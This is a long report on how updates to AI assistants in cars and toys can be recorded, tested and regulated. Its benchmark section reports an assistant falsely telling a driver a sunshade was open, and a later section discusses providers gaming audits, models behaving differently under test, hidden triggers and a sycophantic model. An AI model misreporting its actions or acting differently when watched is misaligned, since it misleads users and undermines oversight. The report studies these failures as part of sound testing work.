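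Marta's claim would be weaker in London. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the old EU directive, so the speaker maker could argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the speaker. She could sue for negligence instead, but she would have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by releasing the model without testing its safety advice. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, began a review of the 1987 Act in 2025.

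British customers also have no direct equivalent of Article 19. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company may modify digital content if the contract allows it and the result still meets the law's standards of quality and description. A customer whose only complaint is that the new assistant is worse may have no right to end the contract.

### The United States

American law already has a retesting rule for toys that is close to what Pendley proposes. An accredited laboratory must test a children's product against the federal safety rules, and the maker must have it tested again after a material change that could affect compliance. Pendley argues that a new AI provider, new conversational abilities or a changed filter should lead to a fresh safety evaluation, just as new stuffing might. But the federal toy standard limits things like small parts, lead and noise, not conversation, so a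 new model can't put a toy in breach through what it says.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can still act against a product that threatens physical injury, such as a toy that teaches a child to light matches. But it can't automatically order a recall, and Murray and colleagues note that virtually all recalls are voluntary. Former employees fear that the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

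A second agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. In March, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) urged it to use this power against sellers of AI toys. The agency could also use it against a company that removes safeguards in an update but still advertises them.

California may soon pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16, under rules that toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) reports are due to start on 1 January. The pause would not cover toys that families already own. Pendley wants online shops to use purchase records to contact those families when a serious risk emerges.

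Liability for injuries depends mainly on state law, for cars as well as speakers. Many states ask whether a product was defective when the company sold it, so their laws, like the old European rule, are hard to apply to later updates. Product liability claims over bad advice are also difficult. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim from two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product.

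A more recent ruling is better for someone in Marta's position. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design, but not the ideas it expressed. If Marta were in the United States, she would therefore do better to challenge the design, such as the missing check on questions about household chemicals, than the assistant's instruction to pour in the bleach.

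## How can a change in behavior be recorded and tested?

To win her case in Lisbon, Marta needs proof of what the speaker told her, and her lawyer will also want to know which model it was using that day. Regulators and consumer groups similarly need a record of what a company changed and test results that show what difference the change made.

### What a useful record contains

Carmakers already record installed software well, in the register behind the RXSWIN, but a hash of each file isn't enough for an assistant. A carmaker can't compute the hash of a model that another company keeps on its own server, and even identical files don't guarantee identical answers. Small differences remain even when the randomness in a model's choice of words is turned off, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the rounding errors depend on what else is in the batch. *Log Probability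 Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4.1 was sent the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities of its possible replies kept fluctuating.

An assistant's behavior can also change a great deal while its model stays the same. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a library of written guidance for simulated in-car tasks and revised the guidance after each round of tests. The share of tasks that the model completed in all three attempts rose from 59.9% to 94.5%. That gain overstates the improvement, because the team tuned the guidance partly on the tasks it reported. On tasks it had not seen, the method scored 70% with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, against roughly 50% for the baseline. Even this smaller gain is as large as one might expect from a new model, and a record of model versions alone would not show it.

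A record that covers all five kinds of change would need roughly these entries.

| Entry | What to store | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, exact version, settings, and whether it runs in the car or on a server | Did the developer replace the model? |
| System prompt | The full text as the model received it, including the developer's own layer | Did an old instruction come back, as xAI said happened with Grok? |
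| Filters | Version and rules, for requests and for answers | Did someone loosen a filter? |
| Vehicle function access | Every function the model may call, its description, and the interlocks that limit it | Could the assistant reach the headlights? |
| Retrieval and memory | Data sources with versions, and what the system may store about a driver | Why did two identical cars respond differently? |
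| Test results | Version of the test set, number of trials, and failures by category before and after | Did the company know that something had become worse? |
| Dates and reach | Start and end times, the cars or accounts affected, and who approved the change | Did this driver have the new version? |

Hashes are still useful when a developer treats its system prompt as a trade secret. The developer can give the carmaker a hash of the prompt on the day of the change. After a crash, an investigator can check the text the developer discloses against that hash.

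The table describes only versions, so settling a dispute like the one over Grok in Toronto would also require a log of the conversation. Few families would want a company to keep recordings from their car for years, so a maker might keep complete logs for a few days and only the commands sent to vehicle functions for longer.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe three problems with information about an update. It may not exist, the people who need it may not be able to get it in time, or it may be too technical or too detailed for them to use. A good internal record solves only the first problem. For example, an investigator can work from the table's entries, but a driver needs one sentence about the lights.

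### Detecting a changed model from its answers

A carmaker that rents its model depends on the developer to report changes. It can check those reports by sending the model the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. An auditor collects one set of answers from a reference, such as the same service a month earlier, and one from the service today. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which the text matches. If answers match more closely within each set than across the two sets, the model has probably changed:

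distance = (average match within the first set) + (average match within the second) − 2 × (average match across the sets)

The test detected every outright swap among 13 models except some within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. Those exceptions matter for assistants because a developer's new model often resembles its last one. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found 11 whose answers differed statistically from those of the model Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

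Later methods are cheaper or more sensitive. Before choosing a word, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and some services reveal the highest of these probabilities. A change to the model's parameters shifts them slightly even if the chosen word stays the same. By measuring these shifts, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found about 2.2 suspected changes per service per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at another provider, Chutes.

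Most services don't reveal these probabilities. To detect changes in them anyway, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied, a method they describe in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. With the randomness at its minimum, a model gives the same first word to most prompts every time, but on these it alternates between the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. Over 23 days the team found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. One provider, Together AI, explained one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model twice the size, so customers who still asked for the old model by name would have received the larger one.

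A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year. To avoid this, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds up the evidence from successive checks and declares a change only when the total passes a threshold. The system logs stable periods and changes, which is close to what a carmaker would want to compare with the reports from the assistant's developer. One alarm was caused by a provider moving to other hardware after a machine failed.

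A developer may also send only some requests to a different model, as in a gradual rollout. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for this by scoring how unlikely the advertised model would be to write each answer. Honest providers use different settings, so the method first corrects for shifts that affect all the answers and then counts the remaining outliers.

The sample sizes and error rates below come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

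| Source | Requests per check | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 (25 prompts, 10 answers each) | Caught compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time (median), with 5% false alarms | Closely related models |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 10 one-letter prompts | AUC 0.915, for $0.14 a year if run hourly | Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace reveal the probabilities |
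| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 15 (5 prompts, 3 answers each) | AUC 0.9, for about $2.20 a year if run hourly | Services that hide the model's reasoning |
| Leshin and colleagues | 800 | Caught four of five kinds of change at the next check | A small change in randomness took 18 checks |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | With 10% of answers from another model, caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings. False alarms at most 6.9% | Needs a copy of the advertised model |

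A weakness of *API-TAIL* is that it excludes Gemini and GPT models, which their developers don't release. The method also failed in a setting that resembles an ordinary version change. It never detected that a tenth of the answers came from the previous release of the same model, served by its developer with default settings.

A carmaker could run most of these checks for a few dollars a year, but an owner couldn't, because speech recognition, the system prompt and the filters are all layers between the driver's voice and the model. Because of these layers, a carmaker should also send prompts through its complete assistant, so that it can detect an edited prompt or filter as well as a new model. An alarm from either kind of check is a reason to test the assistant again, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the change did any harm.

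### An identity that does not depend on the model

Some systems change too often for a list of versions to be useful. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) consider robots that keep learning after sale. A hash of such a robot's model is out of date after the first update, and so is any description of its behavior. They propose identifying the robot instead by a hash of a machine-readable contract, which lists its purpose, its authority, its permitted abilities, what it may remember and who may update it. Learning that stays within the contract is logged and does not change the hash. Any change that widens the contract needs the operator's signature and produces a new hash.

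The March update that gave a car's assistant control of the headlights would widen the assistant's authority, so it would need a signature. The September model swap might not need one. Qin and colleagues require a signature for a new model supplier but only a log entry for staged updates, and a new version from the same developer might count as a staged update.

The contract is of little use unless something enforces it. Qin and colleagues put a gate between the model and the robot's actions, and tried 32 ways of getting past it in a software simulation. A gate that checked the names of actions let 75% of the attempts through, while one that traced what each action would affect let none through. The same difference mattered when drivers switched off their headlights by asking for "all" the lights. Tracing works only if the possible actions are limited and well defined, which is true of a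 list of car functions but not of everything an assistant might do on the open web. Qin and colleagues disclose that they built the system they use as their main example.

Behavioral tests can fail to show which model is being tested. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24 items of a test on following rules, so replacing one with the other would not have changed the score.

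### Fixed answers and newly broken ones

Revalidation means repeating safety checks after a change to show that the earlier results still hold. The basic method for software is regression testing, in which engineers run the same tests on the old and new versions and look for anything that used to work and now doesn't.

An assistant's total score can hide such failures. Suppose the old model gets 950 of 1,000 test requests right. The new one fixes 30 of the 50 failures but breaks 30 requests that used to work. Its accuracy is still 95%, but 6% of the results have flipped. Drivers who relied on the 30 newly broken requests have a worse assistant and no reason to expect it. Ferrario and Hatherley mention a design goal called update compatibility, which aims to limit such flips where people depend on continuity.

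To judge whether accuracy has really changed, statisticians use McNemar's test, which looks only at the flips. If b requests broke and c got fixed, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 30 in each direction the statistic is 0. With 45 broken and 15 fixed it is 900 / 60 = 15, which is strong evidence that the update made things worse.

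Some flips are only noise. If a model had an independent 95% chance of success on every request, two runs of the same version would disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of them, which is more than the 6% in the example. Engineers should run each request many times on both versions. A request that goes from 20 successes in 20 runs to none has broken, whereas one that goes from 19 to 18 probably hasn't changed.

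McNemar's test also counts every flip equally, so a lost joke can cancel out a restored headlight. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, provide a good example of why that matters. They wrote 202 scenarios in which someone gives a car a spoken command, and each scenario specified who was speaking, what the car was doing and which functions were available. The model had to choose one of seven responses:

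- carry out the command
- refuse it
- ask what the speaker meant
- ask for confirmation
- leave it to the driver's manual controls
- treat it as an emergency
- make no function call, because the car lacks the function

If a supplier replaced the small Llama 3.2 3B with the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct choices would rise from 40.1% to 61.4%, an improvement that McNemar's test strongly confirms. But in the 161 scenarios where the assistant should not carry out the command at once, it would do so 22 times instead of 6. The smaller model had looked safer partly because it refused so often. It refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have obeyed, while the larger model refused one. A company would release the update if it judged by the overall score, but would hold it back or add an interlock if it judged by wrong actions.

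### How many trials are enough?

Rare failures need very large tests. If an assistant fails in a fraction p of requests, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound. The table assumes that every day, each of four million cars receives one request of the kind under test, such as a request about a lamp.

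| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day across the fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4 |

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. This is feasible in text, since 30,000 trials at two seconds each take about 17 hours on one connection. Trials with recorded speech in real cars take much longer.

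Published tests are far smaller. The three strongest models that Afroze and colleagues tested recognized all 16 emergencies, but that result is consistent with a model missing as many as 17% of emergencies.

Comparing two versions is more demanding still. To detect a rise in failures from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, meaning that the test catches a real rise four times in five, each version needs about

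n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

trials, at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. In the fleet, this rise would mean 40,000 extra failures a day, so a company has no excuse for missing it. But a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 trials per version. Testing the same requests on both versions reduces these numbers somewhat.

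The fleet itself produces four million trials a day under the same assumption, enough to detect even the smaller rise within hours. But it is hard to know which trials failed, because the car records which lamp went out but not which one the driver meant. A maker could count how often drivers reverse a command within a few seconds, a rough measure that it can compare across versions.

An interlock avoids most of this arithmetic. A rule that keeps the headlights on while the car is moving in the dark depends on only a few facts, such as the car's speed, whether it is dark and what command was given, so engineers can test every combination. They still have to think of every mode the car can be in, as Tesla found when Boombox kept working in Summon mode.

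### What tests of in-car assistants have found

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) is the most detailed public test, and BMW's research arm helped to build it. It connects an assistant to 58 simulated functions and gives it 19 rules, such as never having the high beams and fog lights on together. A second language model simulates the driver. Some of the 240 tasks are ordinary, some are ambiguous, and some are impossible because the researchers removed a function or some data that the assistant needs. Wu and colleagues tuned their guidance on these tasks.

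Each model attempts every task three times. The best model succeeded in all three attempts on an average of 54% of the tasks. On ambiguous requests, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 68% of tasks but all three times on only 36%. The researchers attribute many of the errors to a tendency to satisfy the request even when that means breaking a rule or guessing.

The CAR-bench project page gives examples of such failures. A driver asked for the sunroof to be half open. In one run, the assistant opened it correctly but skipped the required check for rain, so a test that checked only the sunroof's final position would have passed it. In another run, the researchers had removed the function that opens the sunshade. The assistant opened the sunroof anyway and told the driver that the sunshade was fully open too. An assistant could similarly tell a driver that the headlights are on when they are off.

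Repeated attempts also matter when a company compares models. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of four models on question answering and programming, running each question only once changed the models' ranking 29.3% of the time. A carmaker that chose its new AI model based on one run would sometimes pick the worse one.

Other tests are designed to provoke failures. In the competition described in *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026), four automated tools each had two hours to find questions that an assistant would answer from the owner's manual without including a relevant safety warning. One tool imitated hurried speech, with an "um" in the middle of a question about a child seat. The tool from the company Exida had the highest failure rate, with 57% of its questions producing an answer that lacked a warning. Ordinary drivers would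 see far fewer failures, since the tools were built to find them. The language model that graded the answers also made mistakes, scoring 0.824 against human judgments on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect judge.

The competition's organizers also ran two assistants, one from BMW and one open-source, first with GPT-4o mini and then with the newer GPT-5-Chat. On the first of two manuals, a tool called ATLAS could make BMW's assistant omit 57% of the warnings with the older model and 33% with the newer one. For the open-source assistant, the figure was 61% with both models. The new model helped only BMW's assistant, presumably because the two assistants' surrounding software was different. A carmaker therefore can't rely on a model developer's own test results to predict how a new model will perform in its cars.

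Few tests begin with actual speech. Afroze and colleagues assumed that the car had transcribed every command correctly, and CAR-bench works entirely in text. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested four language models with 30 driving commands spoken into a laptop's microphone, and followed each command through speech recognition and the model to the resulting action. This is the right chain to test, but even 30 successes out of 30 would leave a failure rate of nearly 10% plausible. The study also compared the models' choices with those of a simple keyword program, which is sometimes wrong itself.

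### What the engineering standards ask for

ISO 24089, published in 2023, is one of two standards for how carmakers organize this work, and it covers software updates. It sets requirements for the company's procedures, the servers that send updates, the vehicles that receive them, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. The company must check that a package suits the target vehicles, verify and validate it before release, and keep records. The requirements for records of installed software are thorough. But like UN Regulation No. 156, the standard is written for update packages, so it offers little guidance on replacing a model that runs on a server.

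ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with AI itself. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) had described a gap in the main functional safety standard, which did not cover the data sets behind a model, the measures of its performance, or the difficulty of explaining its decisions. ISO/PAS 8800 fills that gap. Under it, companies are expected to define safety requirements for the AI system, show that the data and tests are adequate for them, and write an assurance argument, which explains step by step why the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe. They are also expected to monitor the system in use and evaluate it again when they change it.

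This framework is sensible for an assistant, though a carmaker that has given its assistant no safety rating doesn't have to use it. The UN's experts on AI in vehicles already refer to it in their April 2026 catalogue, which lists relevant standards and frameworks, including ISO/PAS 8800, for each of 23 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Kingdom proposed adding another risk, a lack of independence between the people who develop an AI system and those who verify it. A carmaker runs that risk if its only evidence about a new model comes from the model's developer.

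Neither standard sets a maximum rate of wrong lamps or a minimum number of trials. The company has to choose those figures and defend them.

### Where tests mislead

The formulas above assume that each trial is an independent sample of what drivers say, but test sets seldom meet this assumption. The DeepTest organizers discarded any question that had 25 or more words or contained a word missing from an English dictionary. This kept out nonsense, but also rambling questions and many foreign street names. If a company has a language model rephrase 300 requests a hundred times each, the resulting 30,000 trials provide much weaker evidence than 30,000 requests from different drivers. The best remedy is to use real requests, collected with drivers' consent. Companies have to keep collecting them because people ask for different things once an assistant can do more.

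Long conversations are harder to test, but a test of single questions would never have reached Kumma's worst answers. Memory adds to the problem, since an assistant's answer may depend on something another family member said months earlier. *VehicleMemBench* (2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with several people sharing one car's assistant over a long period. Simulating each history takes many exchanges, which yield far fewer independent trials than the same number of separate questions would.

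A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in its diesel cars that recognized emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. A dishonest model provider could do something similar by sending prompts it recognizes as tests to a better model. Qin and colleagues warn that suppliers could learn an auditor's questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has tried its method against a provider that knows how the method works and reroutes prompts accordingly.

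An assistant can behave differently in tests without any dishonesty. Test prompts often look artificial, and a language model may respond to that as it responds to any other feature of its input. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Testers can reduce these problems by keeping some of their questions secret, replacing them regularly and sending them from ordinary customers' cars, mixed in with everyday requests. They could still miss a hidden trigger like the one in Betley and colleagues' experiment, because they would have to include it in a question by luck.

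## Which changes should need approval before release?

Once a company has recorded and tested a change, someone has to decide whether drivers should get it. An authority could require approval for every significant change, or approve a plan and let the company make changes within it. It could also restrict what the assistant can control without regulating what it says, require companies to release changes in stages, or step in only after harm. A government can combine these approaches, which differ in cost and in which faults they let through.

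### Approving every significant change

An approval means little if the product changes afterwards and nobody checks it again. In *Over-the-Air Updates Should Be Subject to Type Approval*, Abuelsamid (2019), an industry analyst and former antilock-brake engineer, made this argument about vehicle software in general. Abuelsamid cited an update that Tesla sent in 2018 after the product-testing organization Consumer Reports criticized the Model 3's brakes. The car stopped better on dry pavement in new tests, but nobody reran the full certification tests, so it wasn't clear whether the car still met the braking standard.

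Two testing bodies take a similar view, though neither was writing about conversational assistants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, calls for "continuous homologation", in which vehicles are checked against the rules throughout their lives, even for minor bug fixes. It would earn money from those checks. IAMTS (2023), an alliance of vehicle-testing organizations, cites a white paper's argument that safety inspections will matter more as driver assistance spreads, particularly with OTA updates.

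Carmakers and their suppliers have also mostly discussed updates in general. In slides for OICA, Abate accepted SUMS procedures for updates but treated speech recognition as irrelevant to type approval. OICA and CLEPA also submitted papers in January and March 2025 on updates that add functions, according to UNECE's document list.

For an assistant, "significant" would have to refer to the effect on behavior. An authority might define a significant change as one that adds a vehicle function or raises the rate of any category of wrong action by at least one percentage point. The company would then have to test even the changes that turned out too small to need approval.

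The main objection is delay. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviews of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 took a median of 162 days, with a range of 23 to 887. Those reviews covered whole devices, and an authority could probably check one change faster. But if a developer replaced its model every three months, a 162-day review of one version would still be running when the next arrived. The number of reviews would also be a problem. If each of the 16 brands with Google built-in edited its system prompt once a week, authorities would receive 832 applications a year for prompts alone.

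Requiring approval can prevent good updates as well as bad ones when there are too few reviewers, as happened with medical software in Europe. In July 2023, only seven of 35 certification bodies on one tracking list offered an audit within a year, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024). Re-approval was so slow and expensive that manufacturers seldom updated their products, and outdated systems stayed in use.

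Delaying a security fix does the most harm, because attackers can use a known weakness until the fix arrives. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, relies on updates for such fixes, as its *Software updates* explains, and Abuelsamid concedes that type approval may be too slow for safety and security fixes. With a 162-day review, Lynk & Co owners would have waited until August for the headlight fix they got within a day.

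An emergency route would solve much of this problem. A company could immediately release a change that only removed a permission, restored an approved version or closed a known security hole, then send the authority its test results within a few days. Security fixes need some care because a patch that makes an assistant harder to trick may also make it refuse ordinary requests. An emergency route would not reduce the number of routine changes, which would take up most of an authority's time.

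### Approving a plan for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same difficulty with medical devices that use AI. In 2019 it proposed the predetermined change plan, a set of future changes, with test methods and limits, that a regulator accepts in advance. Congress authorized these plans in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

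- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often to expect it. It also states whether software will make the change automatically and whether every device will get it.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks here, before it has seen any results.
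- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep those risks under control.

If an update fits the plan and passes testing, the manufacturer documents it and releases it without seeking approval again. If the update fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it must record the failure and withhold the update. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face seizure of its products or a court injunction.

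The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous one and the original. Suppose a plan allowed every update to be 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the version before. Ten updates could each pass, yet together make the device two points less accurate. The comparison with the original would stop this decline.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a plan in use for updating Fibresolve, an AI device that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated version had to meet the statistical targets that the FDA had accepted for the original's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

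Before such plans were available, manufacturers seldom reported retraining their devices. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI devices through FDA records up to July 2023. Manufacturers had reported updates for only 101 of them, at a median of 17 months after the previous approval, and retraining on new data for only six. Most updates added functions or marketing claims. The need for approval was probably one reason retraining was seldom reported, but the paper also cites the cost of data and the stronger commercial reward for new features. More models may have been retrained, since manufacturers of 22 devices reported a model change without specifying it.

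An experiment in the same study supports testing before release. The researchers trained models to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays from one hospital, then retrained them on 5,000 images from another. One model's AUC rose from 0.782 to 0.850 at the new hospital but fell from 0.878 to 0.610 at the original one. A manufacturer that tested only at the new hospital would have released it as an improvement. A carmaker could make the same mistake by retraining an assistant on data from one country's drivers and testing it only with them.

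Few manufacturers have used the plans so far, though estimates differ. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. Unreliable public records may explain part of the gap. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database did not match its summaries of individual devices for nine of 34 radiology devices with plans. Use is growing, at least in radiology, where 22 of those 34 devices were cleared in 2025.

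Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from these plans. The radiology review found no mention of continuous performance monitoring or triggers for retraining in the public summaries. According to Eglovitch, 70% of devices with a plan for notifying users relied on changes to the label or instructions, and only 33% used a notice on the device's screen. Changing the owner's manual would be a poor way to notify drivers, who are unlikely to reread it after every update.

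### How a plan for an assistant might read

Suppose a carmaker's assistant can operate the cabin lights, windows and navigation. The carmaker expects to change the AI model every few months and edit the prompt often. A simplified plan might contain these entries.

| Permitted change | Tests before release | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the same developer's model | 47,000 varied requests about lights, plus long conversations with simulated children and drivers who see warning lights | At most one wrong lamp, and no category of harmful answers more common than in the original |
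| Edited system prompt | The same safety tests, plus the requests that the edit is meant to improve | No safety test that the old prompt reliably passed may now fail |
| Stricter filter | Everyday and emergency requests | No emergency request blocked |
| Updated owner's manual | Questions about every changed page | Every safety warning still included |

The first limit would keep the plausible rate of choosing the wrong lamp below about 1 in 10,000. The impact assessment would explain why this rate is acceptable for cabin lights, where a mistake is a nuisance, and what an interlock does if the wrong lamp is a headlight. A new vehicle function, a weaker interlock, a different developer or a persona for children would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

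Because a plan like this sets limits on behavior, it works whether the model is replaced on a server or in the car. The authority also doesn't have to read every prompt edit. But the plan is only as strict as its tests, and the company runs those, so the authority would need to inspect the results from time to time and keep some test questions of its own.

The main objection, made by Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. Foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI, and the plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. One author works for the device maker Philips. The European Commission proposed similar plans for medical devices in December 2025, which Freyer and colleagues call a positive but partial step. Unforeseen changes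 are arguably the ones an authority ought to see, but the side effects of even a routine change to a language model are hard to foresee.

A carmaker could respond by writing the plan broadly enough to permit "any improved model". Medical regulators don't accept that. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that a plan is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement". The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes, but it doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A vehicle regulator would have to decide at the start how much detail to require.

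There is also a legal obstacle, because the FDA approves a plan as part of approving a device, and an ordinary car assistant usually has no approval that could include one. Lawmakers would have to create an approval for assistants or attach the plan to an existing process, such as the approval of the headlights or the audit of the carmaker's SUMS. A new approval would be hard to justify for an assistant that only plays music.

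### Restricting what the assistant can control

Another approach is to accept that the model will make mistakes and keep them from affecting dangerous parts of the car. After the Z20 crash, the CleanTechnica opinion piece *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* argued for the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives a program only the access its job requires. It suggested that regulators define "No-Go Zones" for assistants and that drivers always have a physical control to override the assistant.

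The simplest restriction is to leave a function off the list that the model may call. For functions that are useful but sometimes dangerous, an interlock can check each command against the state of the car:

- The lighting controller rejects "headlights off" if the car is moving in the dark.
- The seat controller rejects any large movement of the driver's seat unless the car is in Park.
- The door controller rejects "unlock" above walking speed.

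The seat rule shows why engineers have to go through the whole list of functions, including those that seem harmless. A driver whose seat slides back on the highway may no longer be able to reach the brake.

An interlock can make a large difference. Suppose a model confuses the reading light with the headlights once in 1,000 requests, and the interlock fails once in a million attempts. If the two failures are independent, both happen together in

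1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in a billion requests

With four million requests a day, some car would lose its headlights about once every 250 days, instead of 4,000 times a day. This assumes that the assistant and the interlock fail independently, which is no longer true if one update can change both or if both rely on the same faulty speed reading. An authority that chose this approach should therefore require approval for changes to the interlocks, which are few, simple and easy to test.

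This approach works even if nobody notices that the model has changed. The carmaker controls the interlock, so the protection doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, schedule or test results. The approach also lets the developer send security fixes for the model without delay.

A physical control adds protection if the interlock misses a case, but only if drivers know how to use it. Some Z20 owners had found that the high-beam lever could force the lights back on, but few people would discover that in the dark at highway speed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, announced in 2024 that its 2026 ratings would reward separate physical controls for the turn signals, hazard lights, wipers, horn and emergency call. That policy is aimed at touchscreens, and the announced list did not include headlights.

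Restricting the vehicle functions an assistant can control does not prevent harmful speech or distraction, because interlocks check commands to the vehicle, not what the assistant says. An assistant that controls no vehicle functions can still make a sexual remark to a child, give bad advice about a warning light or draw the driver into a long conversation.

A company can add filters for harmful advice, but they have to assess meaning, because "You can drive home" is good advice when the washer fluid is low and bad advice when the oil pressure is low. Filters will also make mistakes, and later edits can weaken them. Some fixed rules, such as a maximum length for spoken answers while the car is moving, could limit distraction. But a regulator that imposed such a rule would be restricting how conversation can change.

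### Releasing in stages and watching the results

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and continues only if nothing looks wrong. Google already adds customers' accounts to the GM rollout in stages. A regulator could require the company to choose its stages and stopping rules in advance, report serious incidents, and be able to restore the old version quickly.

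Staging limits the number of people a bad change can hurt. If each car makes one request a day and a new model picks the wrong lamp once in 1,000 requests, a release to 1% of four million cars produces about 40 errors a day, compared with 4,000 in a full release. Staging also provides evidence from real drivers. Detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2% takes 2,300 requests, which the 40,000 cars in this first stage would generate in less than two hours. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would take about six days.

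Those times hold only if the company can recognize a failure. OpenAI tested its sycophantic model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. A driver who gets friendly but wrong advice about a warning light won't report it that day, and may never connect it with a later breakdown. Incident reports can miss failures too. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FDA's reporting system can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy in medical AI, because the loss isn't a reportable event. It adds that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback.

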